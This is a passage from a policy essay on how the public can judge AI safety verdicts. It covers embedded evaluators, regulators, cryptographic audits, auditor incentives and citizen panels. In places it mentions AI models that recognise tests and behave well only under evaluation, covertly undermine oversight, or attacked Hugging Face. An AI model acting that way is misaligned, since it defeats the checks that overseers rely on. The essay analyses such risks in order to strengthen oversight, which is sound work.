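| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed |
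| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He approved of all four choices but did not think the programme kept Altman's promise.

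The terms of access support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December and calls it "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

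Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Suppose an engineer tells one of them that a monitoring system failed last month. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but the public will not learn what the engineer said. Engineers may also hesitate to speak after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of the three linked the dispute to his contact with METR.

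OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though some of the worst dangers may arise there, judging by Apollo's argument about the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the executives will see them, but that committee belongs to the organisation under examination.

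A company can also weaken a report by delaying it. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which Constantin described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), include time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are normal for security flaws, because immediate publication would help attackers. But a leading model may be replaced after only ten weeks, so if a report is delayed by a month or two, the public may not read it until the model has been replaced.

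The public can at least learn the terms on which evaluators work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls on evaluators to disclose their methods, access and the conditions of their work. It also asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Transluce has promised to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. That list could be one of the most useful parts of its report for laypeople, because they can understand a refusal without understanding the tests.

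### Reports to governments

A regulator can demand evidence that an invited evaluator can only request. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a full safety report on each of their most capable models to the EU AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. Under the code, they have to publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can also use its powers under the AI Act to demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model.

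European law has not settled how much outside evaluators should see. The code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not say what this means in practice. A citizen also learns little when the AI Office receives a report and takes no action, because its staff may have been satisfied with the report or may not have had time to study it.

Illinois will rely on private auditors. Its SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are legally required, developers cannot quietly stop them, but the requirement alone does not determine how deep the audits go. An annual audit at AAL-1 could miss a great deal at a company that replaces its models every few months.

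The federal government has acted faster, with less explanation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that called for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article's title calls the result a de facto licensing system.

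Everyone could see the withdrawal, but hardly anyone could check whether safety concerns justified it. The government had the power to examine evidence that the public lacked, and it took a drastic step against a leading American company, which suggests that officials took the concerns seriously. But they might have done the same because of a misunderstanding, a dispute with the company or a wish to show their strength. Unless a reader can rule these out, the withdrawal is some evidence of danger, but not proof.

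The models' return was just as hard to interpret. Anthropic might have fixed a real problem in those 19 days, the officials might have discovered they were wrong, or the two sides might have made a deal. The models would be safer only in the first case.

By Lazar's standard, the government could share dangerous technical details only with the public's representatives, but it should have told the public who made the decision and under what rule. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), an article in The Information.

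### Proving a fact without showing the data

Using cryptography, a company can prove some facts while keeping the evidence secret. The company adds random characters to a file, runs it through a hash function that turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. This is called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about the file, because the random characters prevent outsiders from working out the contents by guessing. Changing a single letter of the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same one, so the company cannot change the file later without being found out.

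Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of safety tests and publishes a string for each, then rewrites 100 of the transcripts to hide bad results. An auditor picks 300 of the 10,000 at random and checks them against the strings. Each has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the developer without seeing the other 9,700 transcripts.

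A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less. The usual illustration is a woman who wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, although he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

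Similarly, a developer could in principle prove that a particular model got a certain score on a test without revealing the model or the questions. These proofs take far more computing power than running the model, so they are hard to use with the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests simpler methods, such as letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for the other auditors.

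All these methods still require some trust. A commitment proves that a company has not changed a record since publishing the string, but not that the record was true or complete. When Anthropic's filters were off, so was the logging that would have revealed it, and the company could have committed to every log it had without exposing the fault. A proof of a model's score does not show whether customers use that same model, and even a perfect proof that a model scored 90 per cent is of little use if the test was bad.

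### What access cannot settle

An evaluator may see everything in a company and still lack a good way to find out whether its models are safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes this point in its title. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what the company claims, what the evaluators tested, and why the result supports the claim.

METR assessed Anthropic's claim about how much AI had sped up the company's research, but METR's main evidence was an index of how well the resulting models did on tests. Test scores are related to research progress, but a company could raise its scores by training for the tests without doing better research, or make discoveries that the tests do not capture. More interviews and data would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because there is no agreed measure of research progress.

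The same difficulty affects much of the field. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues from several universities and AI companies wrote that existing methods were insufficient. They doubted that common benchmarks measured what they were meant to, and found that one-off studies rarely worked at a larger scale. AI companies have since given outside evaluators more access, but the science has not caught up. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions about it remain. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

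Tests also lose value as developers learn what evaluators look for. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a model may become better at passing evaluations without becoming safer. Evaluators may also miss abilities that a model conceals.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. As an invented example, suppose a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous one fails it 80 per cent of the time. A pass is then five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one (1 ÷ 0.2). If the dangerous model recognises the test 70 per cent of the time and passes whenever it does, it fails only 24 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.3), and a pass is only about 1.3 times as likely from a safe model (1 ÷ 0.76). Repeating the test would add almost nothing if the model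 recognised it every time.

Evaluators who work inside a company can partly get around the problem of models recognising tests by reading records of what a model did in ordinary work. Apollo Research plans to check such records at OpenAI for attempts by models to undermine oversight during internal use. It will have to rely on OpenAI's monitoring to have recorded any attempts.

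## What makes an auditor's or regulator's verdict worth believing?

A person who cannot judge a developer's safety claim can rely on an auditor, but then she has to judge the auditor. She could look for someone to check the auditor, and someone else to check that person, without ever reaching anyone whose work she can assess herself. Philosophers call this a regress. Pamuk objects that technical transparency leaves laypeople dependent on another powerful group of experts, and the same objection applies to auditors.

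Judging the auditor instead of the model still helps, because some of the questions are easier. A layperson cannot work out whether Mythos 5.1 could replace a weapons specialist, but she needs no training to understand who pays an auditor, who chose it, what it was allowed to see and who could cut text from its report. Journalists and courts can check many of the answers. What she learns about an auditor also stays useful for longer, since it may judge dozens of models over the years.

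The easier questions don't cover an auditor's competence. An auditor with no ties to anyone may still run bad tests, and it takes an expert to notice. Some ties also stay hidden, such as a private promise of a job. And as Levy would point out, a reader who distrusts the journalists and the courts gains little from their checks. But a reader can still learn something useful about an auditor without settling every doubt.

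### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose an auditor passes 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a pass should raise their estimate of the chance that it is safe from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.15).

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that this auditor passes every model, perhaps because it fears losing clients. A safe model then passes with probability 0.965 (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3) and an unsafe one with probability 0.44 (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3). After a pass, the chance that the model is safe is only about 69 per cent.

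If the reader looks into the auditor's funding and contracts and lowers that 30 per cent to 5 per cent, her confidence in the model should rise to about 80 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the model itself. She cannot get past 83 per cent this way, because even an honest auditor would pass one unsafe model in five. To go higher, she would need an auditor with better tests.

Doubts about leniency do not weaken a failing verdict, since an auditor who passes everything never gives one. In this example a fail is 16 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (0.8 ÷ 0.05), whatever the chance that the auditor is a rubber stamp. A single past fail also proves that the auditor isn't one. An unbroken run of passes makes it more likely that the auditor is a rubber stamp. If nine in ten models are safe, an honest auditor has about a 26 per cent chance of passing ten in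 a row, while a rubber stamp is certain to. Ten straight passes therefore raise the chance that the auditor is a rubber stamp from 30 per cent to about 62 per cent.

A second auditor helps most when it is unlikely to share the first one's faults. If it has its own funder, methods and access, and its own 30 per cent chance of passing everything, a second pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 69 per cent to about 83 per cent. If the same funder supports both auditors, and either both pass everything or neither does, the second pass raises it only to about 74 per cent. If they also run the same tests on the same files, they will make the same mistakes, and the chance stays at 69 per cent however many auditors sign the report.

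Relying on the same source of evidence can make auditors less independent of one another, as much as relying on the same source of funding can. Ten auditors who relied on Anthropic's logs would all have missed the gap in its biological filters, because the logging was off too.

### An experiment with honest auditing

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing auditors' incentives makes them more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where a court had required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

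The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator had such a low opinion of the reports that it hardly used them.

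The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a factory could not reward or punish them.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen.
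- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the other factories to measure how honest auditors were under the old system. For one common air pollutant, auditors there had reported only 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of their readings as just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

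The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

The factories also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly kept its severe penalties for extreme violations, so honest audits gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to clean up. Duflo and colleagues found in the regulator's files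 that it threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was only slightly over.

The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories that did not get the new audits. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The study lasted two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

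AI companies, like Gujarat's factories, usually choose who examines them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, says that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend financially on the companies they assess. A central fund would work as well for AI as for pollution. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can examine a frontier model, and an assessor may need weeks to learn a company's systems.

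Backchecks are harder still. Two engineers can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare numbers, but nobody has a correct figure for the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic. A second team could repeat parts of an AI audit, such as running the same test on the same model or confirming that a filter was on when the company said it was. The threat of such checks might make evaluators more careful about the rest of their work, although the Gujarat experiment did not test that.

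### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold them to investors. The investors could not examine each loan, so they relied on ratings from agencies such as Moody's. The bank that issued a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, so it could pick whichever agency was most generous. The agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers across the country might default at once. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

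Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support the explanation based on money. In one, an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex securities more accurately than its ratings staff, who were closer to the business side. The gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

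Credit ratings show that a long public record does not always keep evaluators honest. Agencies had rated bonds for decades, and anyone could see which ones defaulted. But mortgage securities were newer, and their ratings looked accurate as long as house prices rose. AI evaluators have much shorter records, with no catastrophes to test their verdicts against.

Financial rules also required many investors to hold highly rated securities, which guaranteed demand for high ratings whether or not they were accurate. AI is different so far, because few laws make a developer's sales depend on an audit. Laws that require audits could make AI more like the ratings market, because a company that needs a certificate and can choose who issues it has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so the rules on who selects and pays the auditors will matter a great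 deal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it has long lacked the staff to check every part. It therefore authorised some Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid and supervised these employees.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail to about four times the figure it had first given the FAA, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019 after faulty readings triggered the software, and 346 people died in total. Congressional investigators later faulted both Boeing's secrecy and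 the FAA's oversight.

The people checking the aircraft worked for its maker, and this conflict of interest was part of the problem. But even an impartial inspector could have missed the danger if she had assessed only the earlier, weaker version of the software. An AI audit also goes out of date if the company changes the model after the test.

Regulators in many other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's work when they approved the aircraft. A traveller would have been mistaken to count their approvals as separate reassurance, because most rested on the same assessment.

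Embedded evaluators at AI companies are in a better position than Boeing's authorised employees, because they work for outside organisations and can publish. But they have no legal power to stop a release, whereas the FAA could refuse to let an aircraft fly. They also lack the decades of engineering standards that the FAA could apply. The Boeing crashes left wreckage and flight recorders, so investigators could establish the cause, but if a model quietly helped a criminal, investigators might never find out.

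### What evaluators have asked for

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, compares embedded AI evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. But a nuclear inspector works for a regulator that can shut the station down. Embedded AI evaluators have no such employer, so the credibility of their verdicts depends heavily on the terms they agree with each company.

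The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, proposed five conditions for those terms in its open letter of September 2026:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
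3. **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact text only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company cannot use lawsuits to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, and their funding is secure enough to survive such findings.
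5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar work would see, apart from sensitive data about customers, and can talk to staff alone.

The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn meet some of these conditions:

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly met: METR takes no money from frontier developers, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions | Mixed: METR takes no such money, but Goodfire's role looks more like contract work |
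| Different viewpoints | Not met: only METR has employee-like access | Partly met: four organisations, but with separate tasks |
| Openness | Partly met: METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Partly met: assessors can publish, but Transluce cannot report on models used only internally |
| Protection from retaliation | Unclear: the access is voluntary, and Anthropic need not renew it | Unclear: the access is voluntary, and OpenAI need not renew it |
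| Access | Mostly met: company equipment, desks and internal tools | Not met: no internal Slack messages, and limited contact with staff |

OpenAI has more evaluators than Anthropic but shows them less information. OpenAI's evaluators study different questions, so they will seldom check one another's work, and four favourable reports from them would not be four opinions on the same claim. METR works with both companies, which may make the companies' results easier to compare, but any weakness in its methods could affect both sets of results.

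Anthropic could argue that its redactions of METR's report met the third condition, since the letter allows companies to protect intellectual property. The condition would forbid cutting a passage merely because it was embarrassing, but a reader could not tell why a passage had been cut.

The letter's signatories say little about who should choose the evaluators, which was central in Gujarat. They ask for secure funding, similar to Gujarat's central fund, and for several evaluators at each company, who could in principle check one another. They do not ask for random assignment or a bonus for accuracy. A company that met all five conditions could still invite only evaluators it expected to be lenient.

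### The AEF-1 standard

The letter's signatories point to a more detailed set of rules called AEF-1, which the Forum published in December 2025. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, helped write the rules and has explained how it applies them. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed the filters. If its access was too limited, it says so in its public report. It accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses whether it was paid. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not poor results, and it tells readers whether the missing text affects its conclusions.

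SecureBio also keeps part of each test secret from everyone outside the organisation and compares a model's scores on the secret and shared parts. If a developer had trained a model on the shared questions, the model would probably do better on those. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement where it can, so that readers need not rely on the developer's summary.

A layperson could check several of these rules by reading two pages of a report and looking for a statement about money, a description of the evaluator's access and a note on what the redactions affect. An evaluator that left these out would fall short of a standard its peers have accepted.

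*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found large gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The check on employment does not cover people who recently left a developer, once advised it or are waiting for a job offer from it. The rules are weak on ties through family and friends. An evaluator must disclose if one of the developer's competitors owns it, but nothing expressly forbids the competitor from controlling it. An evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back.

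Some of these gaps have simple remedies. Evaluators could publish their donors' holdings in AI companies, bar staff from assessing a former employer for a few years, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. The last gap is harder to close as long as companies decide whom to invite. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). She asked what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts.

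The people who wrote the standard also have an interest in it. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, as Transluce's *Governance* page states, and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. Professions normally write their own first rules, because few others understand the work. But they may be slow to write rules that would cause their members to lose jobs or donations.

### Ties to companies and to effective altruism

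Many AI evaluators used to work for the companies they examine, or may later. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to the evaluator METR.

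METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community is small and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models. Each reply has some force, and somebody who has built a monitoring system does know where to look for its faults. But an evaluator who receives no money can still want a former colleague's good opinion, and the date of an appointment does not show when discussions about it began.

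Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Bak-Coleman traces much of the Forum members' funding to this movement and to billionaires' foundations. He also points to people who have moved between the groups. For example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

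These two kinds of tie could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Someone who hopes to work at OpenAI may play down a problem there, while someone who has spent years warning about AI may see danger too readily. If evaluators who fear AI say that a model's risk is low, as METR did about Anthropic's models in mid-2026, their beliefs give a reader an extra reason to accept the verdict, though their wish to keep their access gives her a reason to doubt it. If they warn that the risk is high, their beliefs are a reason to doubt the warning, and their willingness to risk their access is a reason to accept it. Either verdict is easier to judge if the evaluators explain what evidence would have changed their minds.

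Shared funding is a bigger problem than any single person's beliefs. If a few donors support most of the evaluators, the evaluators may neglect the same questions. A group worried about human extinction might put little effort into testing whether an AI encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself. Several favourable reports from such groups would then provide little evidence about that risk.

Ordinary businesses would have ties of their own if they replaced these groups. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and a contractor depends on its clients more directly than a charity does. Critics of weak auditing may also have a financial interest. In November, Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in a White House agreement on AI. Her firm provides AI assurance services, as the article discloses. She may well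 be right, but readers should know that closing the loophole could bring her firm business.

Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Such fierce competitors are unlikely to agree to this. If they did, a rival's approval would be unusually good evidence, and its criticism much weaker evidence, because the rival would gain from finding a fault.

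### For and against regulators

A regulator can demand documents, punish a company that lies, and return uninvited after an unfavourable report. By Lazar's standard, it also has a better claim to decide for the public if voters can replace the politicians who appoint it. Voluntary arrangements don't offer these safeguards. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' recent openness was good but "only based on their goodwill".

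Regulators can come to serve the industries they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that we should expect this. A single rule may be worth millions to a company but pennies to each citizen, so the company works much harder to influence it. Regulators may also hope for jobs in the industry, or depend on companies for the knowledge they need to regulate them. The FAA relied on Boeing partly for such knowledge. An agency that oversees AI would be at least as dependent on developers, because they employ most of the experts and own the models.

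Politics might lead a regulator to overlook a danger at a company the administration likes or exaggerate one at a company it dislikes. In June 2026 the White House made Anthropic withdraw two models. In September it wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, and an official told Curi that "these people are not 12-year-olds" and that worried companies were free to slow down. Outsiders could not tell whether the evidence or the politics had changed.

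Badly written rules can also make an honest regulator useless. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. A company could truthfully say it had passed the required audit even if the audit had missed what mattered to job applicants.

The Gujarat experiment suggests combining a regulator with independent auditors. The regulator there could close factories, but it could not use that power well while its auditors were lying. Honest auditors changed little at factories that had no reason to fear the regulator. A government could charge AI developers a fee, use it to pay evaluators, and assign those evaluators from a list of qualified organisations. The evaluators could publish their findings without the government's permission. An official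 who favoured the industry would then find it harder to suppress a bad report, and evaluators would have less reason to please the company. The government would still control the list, so a partisan government could fill it with allies. Publishing the criteria for joining and assigning evaluators by lot would make that harder.

In September, California's governor signed a law setting standards for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and another creating a public register of evaluators, Lost Coast Outpost reported. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A layperson could use a register to look up an evaluator quickly, but she would learn very little from a listing if almost anyone could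 join.

Until such systems exist, a verdict is more believable when a government institute and a charity agree on it than when two charities with the same donor do. The institute may fear ministers and the charity may fear losing its access, so they face different pressures.

### Questions to ask of any verdict

A layperson can put these questions to an auditor, a regulator or a company that quotes either of them:

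- Who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who decides whether it can come back?
- Have the evaluator's staff or donors worked for the company, invested in it or been offered jobs there?
- What did the evaluator ask to see, and what did the company refuse?
- Who could remove or delay parts of the report, and would the missing parts have changed the conclusion?
- Has this evaluator ever published a finding that a company or government disliked?
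- Has anyone with different funding and methods examined the same claim?
- Did the evaluator examine the version that people are using now?
- What happens to the company if the verdict is bad?

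## Can a panel of ordinary citizens examine the evidence for everyone else?

A citizen panel, which political scientists call a minipublic, consists of between about 20 and a few hundred people chosen by lot. Organisers often adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and sex. The members hear experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the issue and report to everyone else. One attraction of the panel is its members' independence. An auditor may want a developer to invite it back, and a regulator may have to please politicians, but people chosen by lot usually have neither concern.

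Nobody has time to study every decision that affects them, so citizens have to leave most decisions to others. MacKenzie and Warren (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, argue that a good democracy helps citizens do this sensibly. They think a panel can be a "trusted information proxy", meaning that a person can rely on its conclusion instead of doing her own research. To rely on it, she needs reason to believe that its members share her interests and know enough about the subject.

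They set four conditions for this kind of trust. A panel must resemble the public that the issue affects, exclude people with a direct stake, study the issue for long enough to become competent, and reach agreement. The closer the panel's vote is to unanimous, the more sense it makes to rely on it. A split vote is still useful as a sign that people should look into the issue themselves. People with a direct stake can still appear as witnesses, so a developer could argue its case but not vote.

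Their main example comes from British Columbia, where in 2004 the government asked an assembly of 160 randomly chosen people to assess the province's voting system. After ten months, more than 90 per cent of them backed a complicated alternative. In a referendum the next year, 57.7 per cent of voters agreed, just short of the 60 per cent needed. Most voters knew little about the proposal, but the more voters knew about the assembly, the more likely they were to vote yes.

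By the time of a second referendum in 2009, the public had largely forgotten the assembly, and support fell to 39 per cent. This suggests that many voters had been relying on the assembly. But the wording of the question had also changed, and some groups of voters had come to like the existing system more.

### The science court

A panel that hears only one set of experts may not notice what those experts leave out. Pamuk, who doubts that technical transparency gives citizens power, therefore wants rival experts to confront each other in front of the panel.

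Zeynep Pamuk adapted the idea from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who proposed a "science court" in the 1960s. Scientists would argue both sides of a factual dispute before a panel of scientist judges, leaving questions of value for later. President Ford and 28 scientific organisations supported the idea (Pamuk, *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"*, 2022). In 1976 Minnesota tried to use such a court in a dispute over a power line across farmland, but the farmers rejected it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts (Oxford Political Review, *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, 2024).

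In Pamuk's version, citizens would start the process with a petition and frame the question, ideally so that the answer is yes or no. Scientists would defend each side and cross-examine each other. A jury of randomly chosen citizens would also question the scientists, then advise the government which side to take. The jurors would consider facts and values together, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

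Pamuk does not expect laypeople to argue with experts as equals. In some European courts, professional judges and lay citizens decide cases together, and the citizens tend to follow the judges. She expects jurors to do better when another expert points out the weaknesses in what they have heard. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she agreed that a science court would need a more scientifically literate public, but not jurors with doctorates.

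She also cites a study of American juries from the 1950s and 1960s, in which judges would have reached the same verdict as the jury in most cases. Szafrański (2022), in *Book Review*, objects that those juries were deciding about individuals, not about policies that divide a whole society. The study also provides little evidence about difficult science. More recently, American juries have heard scientists disagree about whether the weed killer Roundup caused patients' cancer. Some juries found for the patients and others for the manufacturer. The verdicts need not conflict, because the patients' cases differed, but they do not settle the scientific question.

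A science court on an AI safety claim would need an opponent who had seen the developer's evidence. METR could have been that opponent when it disputed Anthropic's February risk report. Jurors would have needed no expertise to decide some of the disputed questions, such as whether a company should count a missing survey answer as a "no". They would have found it much harder to decide whether a model's test scores are a good measure of research progress.

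### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon has the best-tested system of citizen panels. Its voters decide many proposed laws directly, and since 2010 panels of 20 to 24 randomly chosen voters have reviewed some of these proposals before the election. Each panel usually spends four or five days hearing both campaigns, questioning experts and talking in small groups. It then writes a one-page statement with its main factual findings and the best arguments for and against. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to every household with a registered voter.

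*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 such reviews in Oregon and four other states. The researchers randomly varied what 10,872 registered voters read, then asked them whether factual claims about the proposals were true. Reading a panel's statement raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points. The average effect on accuracy was small (0.18 standard deviations), but Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. People who read only the panel's statement got 50 per cent of answers right, compared with 44 per cent for those who read only the official guide.

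The statements did not always help. The researchers had enough data to test 69 claims separately. Readers became significantly more accurate on 33 of them and less accurate on three, with no clear change on the rest. (With so many tests, the three bad results may have been chance.)

The effect on votes was largest for a 2010 proposal to lengthen minimum prison sentences. Most panel members said they arrived undecided, and the panel ended up voting 21 to 3 against it. *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015) describes an online experiment in which about two-thirds of voters who had not read the panel's statement supported the proposal, compared with 40 per cent of those who had. The proposal still passed in the election, with about 57 per cent of the vote.

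It is less clear that readers of that statement learned much. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018) reported that the statement had affected their knowledge as well as their voting intentions, but the later analysis of all 13 reviews found no improvement in knowledge on this proposal. Some readers may have followed the panel's lopsided vote, or its arguments may have changed their priorities without teaching them new facts. Following the panel would be reasonable if it had judged well. But the experiments used statements from real panels that had heard both sides, so they do not show whether readers would notice if someone had misled a panel. The experiments with AI safety labels have the same gap.

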